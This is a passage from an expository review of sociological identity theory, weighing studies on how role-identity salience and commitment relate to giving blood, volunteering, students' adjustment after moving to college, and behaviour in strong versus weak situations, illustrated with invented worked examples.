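An identity can strengthen people's intentions without having much effect on what they do. Another meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner, also from 2001, found that the theory of planned behavior accounted for 39 percent of the variation in intentions but only 27 percent of the variation in behavior. Suppose, generously, that intention accounts for all of that 27 percent, and that identity affects behavior only through intention. Then the additional variation in behavior that identity explains is 0.27 times the additional variation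 it explains in intention. The last column of the table shows what this would mean if half of people had a strong identity and half of all people gave.

| Estimate | Added to intention | Added to behavior | Givers per 100, strong against weak identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1998 review | 1% | 0.3% | 53 against 47 |
| Average, later meta-analysis | 6% | 1.6% | 56 against 44 |
| Blood donation | 8% | 2.2% | 57 against 43 |

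Percentages of variation can make differences like these look misleadingly modest when few people do the thing being measured. White and colleagues report that only 3 percent of eligible Australians gave blood. At that rate, the same 2.2 percent of variation would mean that about 5.5 in 100 people with a strong identity gave, against 0.5 in 100 with a weak one. The gap would be only five people in 100, but those with a strong identity would be about eleven times as likely to give.

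White and colleagues tried to measure both people's intentions to give and their later behavior. They asked 203 students at an Australian university about giving blood, money and time over the next three months. They also measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and a general identity as a helpful person, because kind people may both give a lot and describe themselves as donors, in which case the donor identity would only be a sign of their kindness. The researchers concluded that specific identities, such as being a blood donor, mattered more for giving than the general identity or either personality trait.

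The study provides less evidence about whether those identities led anyone to give. Only about half the students completed the second questionnaire, and they were more conscientious than the rest. They also reported their own giving, so those with a strong identity could have exaggerated. Australian blood donors had to wait three months between donations, so a student who had given blood the day before the first questionnaire could hardly give again before the second, however much she thought of herself as a donor.

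Leske and colleagues' study, which concerns eating rather than giving, shows that intention and behavior can have different predictors. They surveyed 719 Australian adults, 461 of whom responded again four weeks later. People who saw themselves as dieters, or as concerned about their weight, had stronger intentions to diet, but intention and past dieting, rather than identity, predicted dieting itself. For eating healthily without dieting, identity did not predict intention but did predict the behavior people later reported.

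That second result is a problem for anyone who uses intentions as a substitute for behavior, but it fits Stryker's theory fairly well. A person can enact a salient identity without planning to. A woman who thinks of herself as a healthy eater may order a salad without deliberating, and a regular donor may give blood at a drive she didn't know about that morning. If identity often works like this, the table understates its effect on giving, because the calculation counts only the effect that passes through intention.

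### Giving time and money

In *Giving time, money, and blood*, Lee, Piliavin and Call (1999) applied a model developed with blood donors to volunteering and charitable donations, and found that it fitted all three kinds of giving. Role identity was among the predictors of people's intentions to give time, money and blood. This identity was stronger in people who thought others expected them to give, had seen others give, felt morally obliged to give, and had given before.

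Other people's expectations seemed to have more effect on past volunteering than on past gifts of blood or money. Lee and colleagues point out that volunteering is the most public of the three. Stryker would expect this difference, because people who see a woman at the food bank every week can treat her as a volunteer and ask where she was when she misses a shift, while nobody need know about a monthly bank transfer to a charity. A feeling of moral obligation was more strongly connected with the role identity for blood donors than for people who gave time or money, perhaps because blood donors have fewer people to remind them that they are donors.

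Studies of volunteers also measure the hours people work, which are closer to behavior than intention is. According to White and colleagues, Grube and Piliavin (2000) found that identity as a volunteer was the best predictor of how much time people gave to the American Cancer Society and of whether they intended to leave. Finkelstein, Penner and Brannick (2005), in *Motive, Role Identity, and Prosocial Personality as Predictors of Volunteer Activity*, similarly found that role identity and the expectations of others were the strongest predictors of how much time hospice volunteers gave and how long they had served.

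Length of service is weak evidence for Stryker's theory, though. If a woman has volunteered at a hospice for ten years and now identifies strongly as a volunteer, the strength of her identity today cannot have caused her to volunteer for the first nine years.

Grube and Piliavin also found that the volunteers who identified most strongly with the American Cancer Society gave fewer hours to other charities. This result comes closer than most to showing role choice. Most research on giving measures a single identity and a single behavior, so it cannot show whether people favor one identity over another. Here, volunteers could have spent a free evening at the Cancer Society or at another charity, and their identity was related to which one they chose. However, a volunteer who spends three evenings a week at the Cancer Society has little time for other charities, and those evenings could also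 be the reason she identifies with it.

The result also helps distinguish a specific identity from general helpfulness. Santa Clara University's *Giving Blood* describes several studies in which active blood donors were more likely than other people to volunteer or give to charity. A helpful disposition could explain that, since it should increase every kind of giving, but it less easily explains why the people most attached to one charity do less for the rest.

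### Does the giving come first?

Thoits set out to show that salience leads people to volunteer more, and that volunteering more improves their well-being. In *Comparisons of Three Salience Constructs* (2013), she analyzed answers from 458 Mended Hearts volunteers, the hospital visitors whose interviews an earlier section describes. According to Indiana University's *Social support from peers*, the project chose 82 of the organization's roughly 250 chapters at random, and the person in charge of visiting in each chapter passed on the survey.

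She measured how important the visitor identity was to people and how ready they were to invoke it, and compared ratings with a ranking. People who spent more hours visiting had a more salient visitor identity in both senses, but the expected effect of salience on hours did not appear. Those with a more salient identity also had better mental health.

Her ratings also predicted more than her ranking did. This fits poorly with a theory that describes a hierarchy, but the reason may only be that rankings leave out information that ratings include.

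The result for hours is a serious challenge to Stryker's theory, particularly because it contradicted Thoits's own prediction. But the volunteers answered only one survey, so she could not observe whether their hours or their identity changed first. Her conclusion about the direction of the effect therefore depends on the assumptions of her statistical model. A study that surveyed new visitors repeatedly from their first week would be more convincing.

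Retirement offers some further evidence because it gives people more time, often for reasons largely unrelated to volunteering. Among 572 Dutch volunteers over fifty, Van Ingen and Wilson (2017) found in *I Volunteer, Therefore I am?* that the volunteer role was more important to the older volunteers' identity. Retirement explained much of this difference, and the extra time retirees spent volunteering accounted for the effect of retirement. A stronger volunteer identity is unlikely to affect when people reach retirement age, so time seems to have strengthened identity here, although some people may have retired early in order to volunteer.

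Identity may still affect giving. A man might give blood because his office holds a blood drive, come to see himself as a donor, and for that reason keep giving after he changes jobs. His early donations would then have led to the later ones through his identity. But early donations could also predict later ones even if identity had no effect.

To see how much difference this can make, suppose that past giving correlates at 0.5 with salience and at 0.6 with later giving. Even if salience had no effect at all, it would correlate with later giving at 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If researchers found a correlation of 0.40, the standardized effect of salience with past giving held constant would be:

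(0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.13

The apparent effect would shrink by two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but they show why a study that predicts later donations from salience needs to control for earlier ones. Even then, the estimate could be too low, because if salience was one reason people gave in the past, holding past giving constant removes some of the real effect of salience.

### Could habit explain it?

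Past giving might predict later giving because of habit. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, argue that people often repeat past behavior automatically where habits can form, but decide by deliberate reasoning where habits are unlikely to form.

Giving blood seems unlikely to become a habit in this sense, because Australian donors could give only about four times a year and each donation requires making an appointment, travelling to it and having a needle inserted. By contrast, a volunteer who has visited patients every Tuesday afternoon for a few years may drive to the hospital without asking himself whether he wants to go, and he might do so even if the role no longer mattered much to him. Habit is therefore a stronger rival explanation for the volunteer hours in Thoits's study and in Finkelstein and colleagues' than for the blood donations in Callero's.

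Blood donors may still keep giving for reasons other than habit or identity. Someone who lives next to the blood center, has never minded needles and gets time off work to donate will probably give often this year and next. Controlling for past giving removes much of the effect of both these circumstances and habit, but it doesn't show which of them led to the repeat donations.

A better test would examine what donors do when their routine is interrupted. If a company stops holding blood drives in its building, employees who gave out of habit or convenience should mostly stop giving. Those with a salient donor identity should be more likely to seek out the nearest donation center. Researchers would need to measure salience before the drives end and compare employees who had given equally often. If salience did not predict who went to the center, it would be hard to argue that it had kept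 employees giving at work.

Researchers could test this even more directly by strengthening people's identity as donors without having them donate, then checking the blood center's records. There has been little research of this kind. In the closest example, Collier and Callero strengthened high-school students' identity as recyclers by having college students model recycling for them in 18 sessions over six weeks. A blood service could hardly spend that much time on each potential donor.

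Talking about donation might be an easier first step than donating. *Donating blood in a team* (Baker, 2025) cites evidence that people with a strong donor identity do more to promote donation online, and that donors who talk about giving become more likely to agree when someone asks them to give. This complicates the usual survey questions about salience, which ask how readily people would mention an identity. If a woman tells her colleagues that she gives blood, one of them may ask her to come along next month, and she may feel that she can't refuse. Her readiness to mention the identity would then lead to a donation, but partly because a colleague acted on what she said.

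Team donation would also let researchers test Stryker's whole sequence, since a team gives people relationships that depend at least partly on being a donor. Researchers could measure people's friendships and the salience of their donor identity before a team forms, measure both again some months later, and use the blood center's records to track donations. If people who made friends on the team developed a more salient donor identity, and then gave more than teammates with the same donation history, the results would support both steps. If they gave more only while their friends were still donating, the friendships would seem to matter more than the identity.

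## How does the ranking change when a person's relationships change?

When people lose the relationships that supported a salient identity, they tend to look for new relationships in which they can keep acting on it. The identity keeps its place in their salience hierarchy if they find them, but otherwise becomes less salient and may fall below others. The main evidence comes from Serpe and Stryker, who surveyed American college freshmen during their first semester.

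### Why the move to college is a useful test

Nora, a hypothetical student, played the cello in a youth orchestra at home. When she moves into a college dormitory two hundred miles away, she stops seeing the conductor, the other cellists and the friends who came to her concerts. She still thinks of herself as a cellist, though, and would tell her new roommate about it. Her commitment to the identity has dropped sharply, but its salience has stayed about the same.

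People like this are rare in settled life, where someone with a salient identity usually also has many relationships that depend on it. That makes it hard to tell which of the two causes what happens later. The uncertainty in an estimate of either effect is proportional to 1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between commitment and salience at the start. To get the same precision, a researcher needs about two and a half times as many people when the correlation is 0.8 as when it is 0.3.

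Students who go away to college also lose touch with their old friends whether or not they have lost interest in what they did together. If Nora had left her orchestra while living at home, it might have been because she had already lost interest in music, which would then explain both the lost friendships and the lower salience. But the move is not a perfect experiment, because students choose their colleges. A devoted cellist may pick a college with a good orchestra, or one close enough to home that she can keep playing in her old orchestra.

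### Serpe's test of mutual influence

In *Stability and Change in Self* (1987), Serpe tested whether commitment affects salience more than salience affects commitment. The data came from 320 freshmen who answered questionnaires at three points in their first semester. According to Serpe and Stryker, the panel covered six identities: student, athletic or recreational, extracurricular, personal involvements, dating, and family.

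A model of mutual influence has the same form as the earlier one for prominence and salience, with commitment in place of prominence. The coefficient *b* now measures the effect of earlier commitment on later salience, and *d* measures the effect of earlier salience on later commitment. The stability coefficients, *a* for salience and *c* for commitment, show how well a student's position on each measure at one survey predicts their position on it at the next.

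To see how the relative size of *b* and *d* affects the outcome, suppose Nora arrives at college with a cellist identity one standard deviation more salient than average, but with commitment one standard deviation below average. Suppose also that both stability coefficients are 0.7. The table shows what would happen if the stronger influence were 0.3 and the weaker 0.1. These numbers are all invented.

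| Survey | Salience if *b* is stronger | Commitment if *b* is stronger | Salience if *d* is stronger | Commitment if *d* is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Third | 0.10 | −0.38 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

Either way, the gap between salience and commitment closes. If commitment has more influence, this is mainly because Nora stops thinking of herself so readily as a cellist. If salience does, it is mainly because she finds other musicians.

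Serpe found that commitment and salience affected each other, but commitment had the stronger effect. The encyclopedia article *Identity Theory* treats this as confirmation of Stryker's hypothesis about their relative influence over time. Serpe's finding is better evidence than the Indianapolis survey of religious identity, because Serpe could compare students who began with equally salient identities and see whose became more salient later.

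Measurement error is one of two things that could still make commitment look more influential than it is, because a poorly measured cause appears to have a smaller effect than it really has. Students can probably report how many people they know through a sport more accurately than they can predict what they would tell a stranger. If so, measurement error would shrink the estimate of *d* more than the estimate of *b*.

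The other is timing. Nora may decide within days to look for an orchestra but need months to make friends there. Not hearing from her old friends, however, could affect how she thinks of herself within weeks. Surveys taken a few weeks apart would then detect more of commitment's effect on salience than of the reverse, and surveys taken a year apart might find something different.

Serpe also began to examine how the amount of choice in a role changes these relationships. The six identities suit this question because students have more choice about some than others. A freshman can hardly avoid acting as a student, since she has classes and exams, but nobody makes her play a sport or go on dates. Friendships would probably matter more for the salience of an athletic identity than for that of a student identity, because the college keeps treating her as a student even if she makes no friends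 in class. The encyclopedia article lists the effect of choice as an extension of the theory that researchers had begun to work on, not as an established result.

### How students tried to replace lost relationships

Serpe wrote another study with Stryker in the same year, *The Construction of Self and the Reconstruction of Social Relationships*, about what students did after the move weakened their old relationships. According to the encyclopedia article, students with a highly salient identity joined suitable organizations to try to rebuild relationships in which they could act on that identity. When this did not work, the identity became less salient.

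Applied to Nora, the sequence would run as follows:

1. Her relationships at home make the cellist identity highly salient.
2. She moves, and most of those relationships weaken or end.
3. The identity stays salient for a while, because she brings it with her.
4. Because it is salient, she auditions for the college orchestra.
5. If she gets in and makes friends there, her commitment recovers and the identity keeps its place.
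6. If she doesn't, fewer people treat her as a cellist, and the identity becomes less salient.

Salience affects commitment in the fourth step, and commitment affects salience in the last two. The two directions of influence Serpe found are therefore compatible and may operate at different times. A person's existing identities guide the search for new relationships, and the result of that search then affects which identities remain salient.

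An identity can also rise in rank because another one falls. Suppose Nora would have rated her chance of mentioning the cello to a stranger at 8 out of 10 in September, and her chance of mentioning her studies at 6. If the first rating falls to 5 by December and the second stays at 6, her student identity now ranks above her cellist identity. A survey that measured only the student identity would not show this change.

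Serpe and Stryker found that the salience of the freshmen's identities was reasonably stable over the semester, even though the students had lost so many relationships. They report that the structure of a student's identities stayed the same if the student could re-establish the earlier kind of relationships. Stable salience therefore doesn't show that relationships hardly matter. On this account, an identity can be stable because the person has worked hard to keep it going.

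Family relationships are harder for Nora to replace than her orchestra. In a 1993 study of the same freshmen, Serpe and Stryker looked at students who had a highly salient family identity but could not easily act on it because they were far from home. Students with strong family ties before college were much more likely to form new relationships that were similarly close.

This result fits Stryker's sequence less well than joining organizations does. A close friend down the hall may give Nora the intimacy she is used to, but does not treat her as a daughter, so the friendship should do little to keep the daughter identity salient. Nora may be looking for closeness rather than a chance to enact an identity. People who grow up in close families may also be good at making close friends wherever they are.

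A similar problem affects the students who failed to rebuild their relationships. If Nora fails her audition, she loses the chance to make friends in the orchestra, but she also learns that she may not play as well as she thought. Hoelter found that people have more salient identities in roles they think they perform well, which suggests that this news alone could make the identity less salient. She might also have auditioned half-heartedly because she was already losing interest. It would be better to compare students whose college has an orchestra with equally keen students whose college disbanded its orchestra after they enrolled, because the second group would have lost the opportunity without failing at anything.

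### Keeping an ethnic identity in a new place

Ethier and Deaux (1994), in *Negotiating Social Identity When Contexts Change*, studied a similar move among Hispanic students at two Ivy League universities where most students were not Hispanic. They interviewed 45 first-year students in late fall and 39 of them again in February. The last interviews were in May, and 36 students took part in all three rounds. Most were Mexican-American or Puerto Rican, and all lived on campus.

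Ethier and Deaux worked mainly from social identity theory, which Tajfel began, rather than from Stryker's theory. To measure how strongly students identified as Hispanic, they used statements such as "Being Hispanic is an important reflection of who I am". In Stryker's terms, these statements measure prominence, not salience, so the study tests a similar idea with a different measure.

They predicted that students who kept a strong ethnic identity would do so by "remooring" it, or detaching it from old sources of support and attaching it to new ones. To measure old support, they asked about the parents' birthplaces, the language spoken at home, and how many neighbors and high-school friends were Hispanic. To measure new support, they asked about Hispanic activities at college and the share of current friends who were Hispanic. The table shows how strongly each of these measures, and the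 importance students gave to being a son or daughter, correlated with ethnic identification.

| Possible support for the identity | Late fall | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural background at home | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Importance of being a son or daughter | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Hispanic activities and friends at college | not yet measured | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Average identification hardly changed over the year. Ethier and Deaux concluded that campus life had replaced home background as the support for the students' identity.

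The evidence that campus involvement became a support is stronger than the evidence that home background stopped being one. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.14 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.42 among 45 students, and about −0.15 to 0.49 for the correlation of 0.19 among 36 students. These intervals overlap so much that the link with home background may not have weakened at all. The correlation of 0.62 with campus involvement, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

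Students who had been more involved in Hispanic culture before college were more likely to take part in it on campus (correlation 0.41). This resembles what Serpe and Stryker found, but the reason may be different. Serpe and Stryker's students joined organizations because an identity was salient, whereas a student who grew up speaking Spanish may find it easy to befriend other Spanish speakers regardless of how salient her Hispanic identity is. Several students told the interviewers that being around people who shared their language and had similar experiences had made it easier to adjust.

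After Ethier and Deaux controlled for identification in February, campus involvement accounted for 30 percent of the variation in how students' identification changed by May. Students who were more involved came to identify more strongly as Hispanic, while those who were less involved came to identify less strongly. The average stayed stable even though these two groups changed in opposite directions.

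The process seems to have been different for students from less Hispanic backgrounds. They were more likely to feel that their ethnicity was under threat at college, for instance because it seemed incompatible with the people they were meeting. Students who felt this in the fall later felt worse about being Hispanic, and those who felt worse went on to identify less as Hispanic.

Stryker's sequence does not obviously explain this decline. These students had fewer Hispanic friends to lose when they left home, so the move should have reduced their commitment less. Relationships may still be part of the explanation. The questions about threat included whether students were unable to talk to their college friends about their family or culture, and someone who answers yes has friends who do not support the identity. But the results also suggest that how people feel about an identity can affect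 how strongly they hold it, independently of how many relationships depend on it.

Ethier and Deaux suggest that some of these students felt conflict because the university categorized them as Hispanic when they did not strongly identify that way. In Stryker's terms, other people had placed them in a position they did not fully accept. A freshman who doesn't think of herself as an athlete can avoid the track team, but she cannot as easily stop others from treating her as Hispanic.

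This difference limits how far the study can support a theory of role identities. Ethier and Deaux suspected that remooring is especially characteristic of identities not tied to specific role relationships. Many people can support an ethnic identity, including roommates, professors and members of a cultural club, while only a few can support the identity of a particular couple's daughter.

### From science programs to graduate school

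The college studies mostly concern people who have lost relationships, but research on science students examines the effect of new relationships supplied by a university. Merolla and Serpe (2013) used a national study of undergraduate science majors to examine who went on to graduate school. According to the summary by Atkins, Dougan and colleagues (2020) in *Looking at Myself in the Future*, students with a more salient science identity were more likely to enter graduate school, and salience mediated the effect of enrichment programs on entry. The programs seem to have worked at least partly by making the science identity more salient.

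This goes further than the 2012 analysis of science students described earlier, which tested the effect of salience only on their intention to have a scientific career. Those researchers found that, among 500 students who had since graduated, those who entered graduate school or a scientific career had reported stronger intentions than those who left science. But they did not test whether salience predicted what the graduates did. Entering graduate school is much closer to role choice than answering a question about it, since a graduate could take a job or do something unrelated to science instead. It also gives people new relationships with scientists, so the choice may help keep the identity salient, as joining an orchestra might for Nora.

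A program can also affect entry to graduate school in ways unrelated to identity. The Chancellor's Science Scholars program at the University of North Carolina, which Atkins and colleagues studied, helps students with applications and test preparation. It also requires them to join a laboratory, write a thesis and apply to four doctoral programs. A student who met these requirements would be more likely to enter graduate school even if she never came to think of herself as a scientist. To show that identity matters, researchers have to compare students who had the same practical help but whose scientist identities differ in salience.

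Atkins and colleagues interviewed 24 seniors in the program. Those with research mentors tended to identify strongly as scientists, while those without mentors varied. A mentor who treats a student as a colleague gives her the kind of recognition Stryker thought an identity required. But because the interviews took place at the end of college, they can't show whether the mentors strengthened the identity or whether students who already saw themselves as scientists looked harder for mentors.

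The surveys of science students also offer some evidence about losing relationships. Students who left a training program later had a less salient science identity than those who stayed, even when the researchers controlled for earlier salience. Stryker would expect this, because those who left had given up a group that required its members to remain in science. But unlike freshmen who leave home, many of them may have left because they already planned to do something else.

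### Do later panels find the same order?

Researchers have tested the whole sequence from commitment to salience to role performance several times, but they have much less evidence that commitment influences salience more than salience influences commitment. Serpe and Stryker cite eight publications, besides the 1982 study of religion, in support of the basic theory. Four of the eight, including Serpe's 1987 test, use data from the same 320 freshmen. If those students were unusual, or if the questions measured commitment badly, all four could be wrong for the same reason.

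The later panel of science students is larger and covers more time. One analysis of it found that students with a highly salient science identity kept their intention to become scientists over three years, regardless of their mentoring, funding and research experience. Frequent contact with other committed science students kept the identity salient. This supports the claim that relationships maintain an identity, but it does not show whether relationships affect salience more than salience affects relationships. The 2012 analysis found effects in both directions but lacked the early measure of commitment needed to compare them fairly. Brenner, Serpe and Stryker used three waves of data from students at 48 universities to study a separate question, whether prominence comes before salience.

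One semester is also a short time to observe people rebuilding their relationships. A student who has found no orchestra by December may find one the following year, and her cellist identity may recover. In that case, Serpe and Stryker would have observed a temporary dip. But the identity may instead have faded so much that she no longer looks for an orchestra, which would mean that a few months without support can change a person's hierarchy permanently. Researchers would need to survey the same students in later years to find out which happens.

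Students who fail to make new friends may be especially likely to go home or stop answering surveys. Ethier and Deaux lost a fifth of their sample between fall and May, and another 16 students had agreed to take part but never came to the first interview. If the students who struggled most dropped out, the results would make it look easier to keep an identity after a move than it is.

The freshman panel measured six identities, more than most studies do, but left out some that could rank first. A student whose athletic identity declines may have become more religious or more involved in a paid job, neither of which the panel measured. Researchers could then see that the athletic identity had become less salient, but not which identity had overtaken it.

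Freshmen can also replace lost relationships unusually easily, because a college has dozens of clubs and thousands of people their age, many of them looking for friends. A man who retires from a steel mill in a small town loses his relationships as a steelworker too, but he can't join another mill. Stryker's account implies that his identity as a steelworker should become less salient over the following years, unless he keeps seeing the people he worked with. If it stayed just as salient after those relationships ended, that would be stronger evidence against the theory than anything likely to come from a college.

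Retirement would also make it easier to see which influence is stronger, particularly if the mill forced everyone to leave at the same age. Researchers could measure commitment and salience a year before the men retired and at intervals for several years afterward. The Dutch study of older volunteers, discussed earlier, shows that retirement can strengthen a volunteer identity, but it examined the role's importance and the time people gave to it, not changes in their relationships. Stets and Serpe's handbook chapter *Identity Theory* still lists identity formation and change among the subjects for future research.

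## When does the ranking decide behavior, and when does the situation?

In an open situation, where a person could reasonably act on more than one identity, their salience hierarchy should determine what they do. When only one course of action is workable, the situation determines behavior, and people with different hierarchies mostly do the same thing. A steelworker whose mill has closed can't go to work there, however salient his identity as a steelworker still is.

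### What makes a situation open

According to the encyclopedia article *Identity Theory*, Stryker's theory applies only if the alternatives are "reasonably, and reasonably equivalently, open" to the person.

"Reasonably" rules out options that people have only in a philosophical sense. A prisoner could refuse to return to his cell and accept the punishment, but we learn little about his identities when he goes back. "Equivalently" rules out choices in which one option has far worse consequences than the other. If a father would lose his job by taking his children to the zoo on a workday, going to work does not show that his worker identity is more salient than his father identity.

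Prisoners and free people differ only in how much choice they have about which role to act on. A prisoner with a free hour may be able to write to his daughter or go to chapel, and the theory applies to that hour as it does to a free person's Saturday. A bus driver halfway along her route is legally free but has hardly any choice of role. People with little money or little control over their working hours will have fewer chances to choose between roles than others, so salience should explain less of what they do overall, even if it explains their free choices equally well.

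Equivalent options and Stryker's idea of commitment are compatible if we separate what a person loses by making one choice from what he loses by giving up an identity. A man deeply committed to being a father has many relationships that depend on it, so he appears to have more to lose by playing golf than by going to the zoo. If that made the two options unequal, the theory would not apply to the people whose commitment is strongest. But although he would lose many friends if he stopped being a father, none of them will drop him over one afternoon of golf. The distinction works less well for a choice he makes every week, since missing enough Saturdays may end some of those relationships.

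### One person in three situations

Marta is a hypothetical paramedic with a nine-year-old son. Her identity as a mother is more salient than her identity as a paramedic. The order is reversed for her colleague Joan, who also has a son.

While the two women are on duty, a man collapses in the street. Their employer, the bystanders and the man all expect them to act as paramedics. Stryker's theory gives no reason to expect that one would treat him and the other would not. Their hierarchies might affect smaller things, such as whether Marta mentions her son to the man in the ambulance.

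On another day, Marta's two identities compete. Her son is singing in a school concert at six, and at four a colleague asks her to take his evening shift. Her husband can go to the concert and somebody else can take the shift, so she could reasonably do either. The theory predicts that Marta will probably go to the concert and that Joan would probably take the shift in the same position. The theory works best in situations like this, because each option clearly belongs to one role.

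Later, an airline cancels Marta's flight and she spends three hours alone in an airport, where nothing calls for a mother or a paramedic. Stryker would expect her to find a way to act as a mother anyway, perhaps by choosing a present for her son or talking to a family in the next row. Stets and Burke (2000), in *Identity Theory and Social Identity Theory*, describe people who do this as creating a new situation. They give the example of Serpe and Stryker's college freshmen, who tended to decorate their new rooms as they had decorated their rooms at home, which reminded them and others of who they were. (The students may also just have brought the same posters.)

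The airport is a less decisive test than the concert. Marta may fall asleep or read a novel, and the theory does not predict whether she will act on any role identity at all.

A simple model shows how the ranking and the situation could combine:

log odds of acting as a mother = *s* − *p*

Here *s* is how much more salient the mother identity is than the paramedic identity, and *p* is how strongly the situation favors acting as a paramedic. In the table, *s* is 1 for Marta and −1 for Joan. The last column gives the correlation between hierarchy and behavior in a group where half the people are like Marta and half are like Joan. The values of *s* and *p* are invented.

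| Situation | *p* | Marta acts as a mother | Joan acts as a mother | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert against shift, or airport | 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| The colleague begs her to take the shift | 1 | 50% | 12% | 0.41 |
| The man collapses | 4 | 5% | 1% | 0.13 |

The concert and the airport share a row because *p* is zero in both: the demands cancel out at the concert, and there are none at the airport. In this model, a low correlation can mislead. Salience has the same effect on the odds in every row, with Marta's odds of acting as a mother about 7.4 times Joan's. But the correlation falls when a man has collapsed, because almost everyone treats him, which leaves little variation for salience to explain.

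### Strong and weak situations

Personality psychologists have a similar idea, the strong situation hypothesis, based on Walter Mischel's work in 1977. Marginal Revolution's *Sentences to ponder, The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (2015) quotes a summary of it by Tama Leventhal, Véronique Dupéré and colleagues. In a weak situation, people have no clear clues about how to behave and many options, so their personality differences show. In a strong situation, people have so little choice that everyone behaves in much the same way. The man's collapse is a strong situation, and the airport is a weak one. A later section discusses whether a prompt can be a strong situation for a language model.

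The evidence that strong situations reduce the effect of personality is less solid than the hypothesis's popularity suggests. In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the claim's origins, examined the evidence, and found a gap between the two. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) are more favorable, and note that many studies support the general idea. But they also observe that psychologists often treat it as a truism, and suggest that its intuitive appeal may have discouraged research on situational strength in its own right.

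Both assessments could be correct. Many studies might find lower correlations in strong situations even if nobody had measured the strength of the situations well, and the lower correlations might only reflect the lack of variation in the last row of the table. To show that a strong situation weakens the effect of a trait or an identity, researchers would have to compare odds, which takes a lot of people. When the man collapsed, only about five of 100 people like Marta and one of 100 like Joan would act as mothers, too few to estimate the difference in odds precisely.

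Few options and clear clues also do not always go together. Leventhal and colleagues use the strong situation hypothesis to suggest that individual differences could matter more in highly disadvantaged neighborhoods. Stryker would probably expect residents to have fewer open situations than others, because they have less money and fewer places to go. A teenager who can spend the evening only on the street corner or in his grandmother's apartment has little choice of setting, but may get few clues about what to do in either. Researchers who apply the hypothesis to identities therefore need to specify whether they mean the number of options or the clarity of the clues. Serpe's comparison of student roles that allow more or less choice, described earlier, concerns options.

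### Would students admit to undeserved points?

Carter (2013), in *Advancing Identity Theory*, tested whether an identity still affects behavior when other people push in the opposite direction. At an American university, 343 undergraduates first completed a survey measuring their moral identity, or what being a moral person means to them. Later, in a laboratory task, they received more points than they deserved and could admit it. Carter activated the moral identity for only some of the students. Students did the task alone, in a group, or in a group where a majority pressed them not to admit the error.

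When the moral identity was active, students acted in line with what it meant to them in all three settings. The result for the third setting is the most interesting because a student who speaks up among people who want her to keep quiet has to accept some unpleasantness, while one who keeps quiet might just be avoiding an argument.

Despite this finding, moral identity could have mattered much less under pressure without the experiment detecting it. If Carter divided the students evenly among the six combinations of activation and setting, each group had about 57. With groups that small, a correlation of 0.40 between moral identity and honesty among students working alone would not differ reliably from a correlation of 0.10 among students under pressure.

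Carter's result also concerns a later step than role choice, because Carter chose which identity to activate and then examined what students did. In that sense, the situation determined which identity guided the students' behavior. The task also didn't offer a choice between two roles, like the choice between the concert and the shift, so a student who kept the points was not acting as an athlete or a daughter instead.

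Other work, apparently from the same project, suggests a somewhat different answer. Stets and Carter (2007) planned a survey and an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, on moral identity, its activation, group membership and the relative status of group members. *Examining the Social Context in Identity Theory*, a dissertation from that university, reports an experiment in which people could behave immorally to gain an advantage over others. Both moral identity and group membership predicted their behavior, and moral identity mattered even when the researcher had not directly activated it.

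The dissertation attributes this to the moral identity being so general that it applies in almost any situation. That is plausible, because an opportunity to cheat may be enough to make people think about whether they are honest. If so, the moral identity may also have been at least partly active among the students in Carter's comparison group. The explanation would not apply to most role identities, such as being a cellist, because an opportunity to cheat would rarely bring them to mind.

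### Salience as a product of the moment

Social identity theorists would look first at the situation, even when it is open. They use "salient" to mean that an identity is active and affects what the person perceives and does. Stets and Burke describe the difference in terms of probability, with salience either 0 or 1 for social identity theorists and anywhere in between for Stryker.

The psychologist Penelope Oakes proposed in 1987 that salience depends on accessibility and fit. Accessibility is how ready a person is to use a category, given their current tasks and goals and what they expect to encounter. In her example, the category "taxi" is accessible to someone in a hurry near a taxi stand. Fit is how well the category matches what the person perceives, and it has two parts. A category has comparative fit if the people in it seem to differ less from each other than from people outside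 it. It has normative fit if they differ from outsiders in the way the culture leads one to expect.

In a hypothetical meeting, three paramedics and three managers rate two proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor).

| Person | Close a station | Hold meetings in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, paramedic and parent | 2 | 2 |
| Paramedic and parent | 3 | 5 |
| Paramedic, no children | 4 | 9 |
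| Manager and parent | 7 | 1 |
| Manager, no children | 8 | 6 |
| Manager, no children | 9 | 8 |

One way to measure comparative fit is to divide the average difference between people in different categories by the average difference between people in the same category. On closing the station, paramedics and managers differ by 5 points on average, while people with the same job differ by 1.33, a ratio of 3.75. Grouping the same six people into parents and non-parents gives a ratio of only 1.10. On evening meetings, the ratio is 0.74 by job and 2.14 by parenthood.

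Oakes's account therefore implies that Marta will tend to see herself as a paramedic during the discussion of the station and as a parent ten minutes later, provided both categories are accessible to her. Normative fit would strengthen this tendency, because people expect paramedics to resist closing stations and parents to dislike evening meetings. If the managers had wanted to keep the station and the paramedics to close it, comparative fit would have been just as high but normative fit much lower.

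None of Marta's relationships changed during those ten minutes, so her commitment cannot explain why she began to see herself differently. Stryker could reply that he defined salience as a probability across situations, which allows for such changes. That defense is fair, but it means that the agenda is a better predictor than her hierarchy of how Marta will think of herself at 3:40.

The rival account is also incomplete, because it does not explain why people bring different goals to the same situation. Stets and Burke find it ironic that theorists so interested in how identities become active attribute activation to differences between individuals and situations, apparently without connecting those differences to social structure. Stryker offers a possible explanation. If most of Marta's friends know her as a mother, she has more reason than a parent with fewer such friends to come to the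 meeting wanting to protect her evenings at home. That goal makes the parent category more accessible to her.

Fit also depends on what a person perceives. Anderson and Matheny ask whether something in the situation triggers an identity or whether an already active identity determines what a person notices. Noticing that the parents agree with each other may lead Marta to think as a parent, or she may notice it because she arrived already thinking as one. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring how people see themselves just before the meeting as well as during it.

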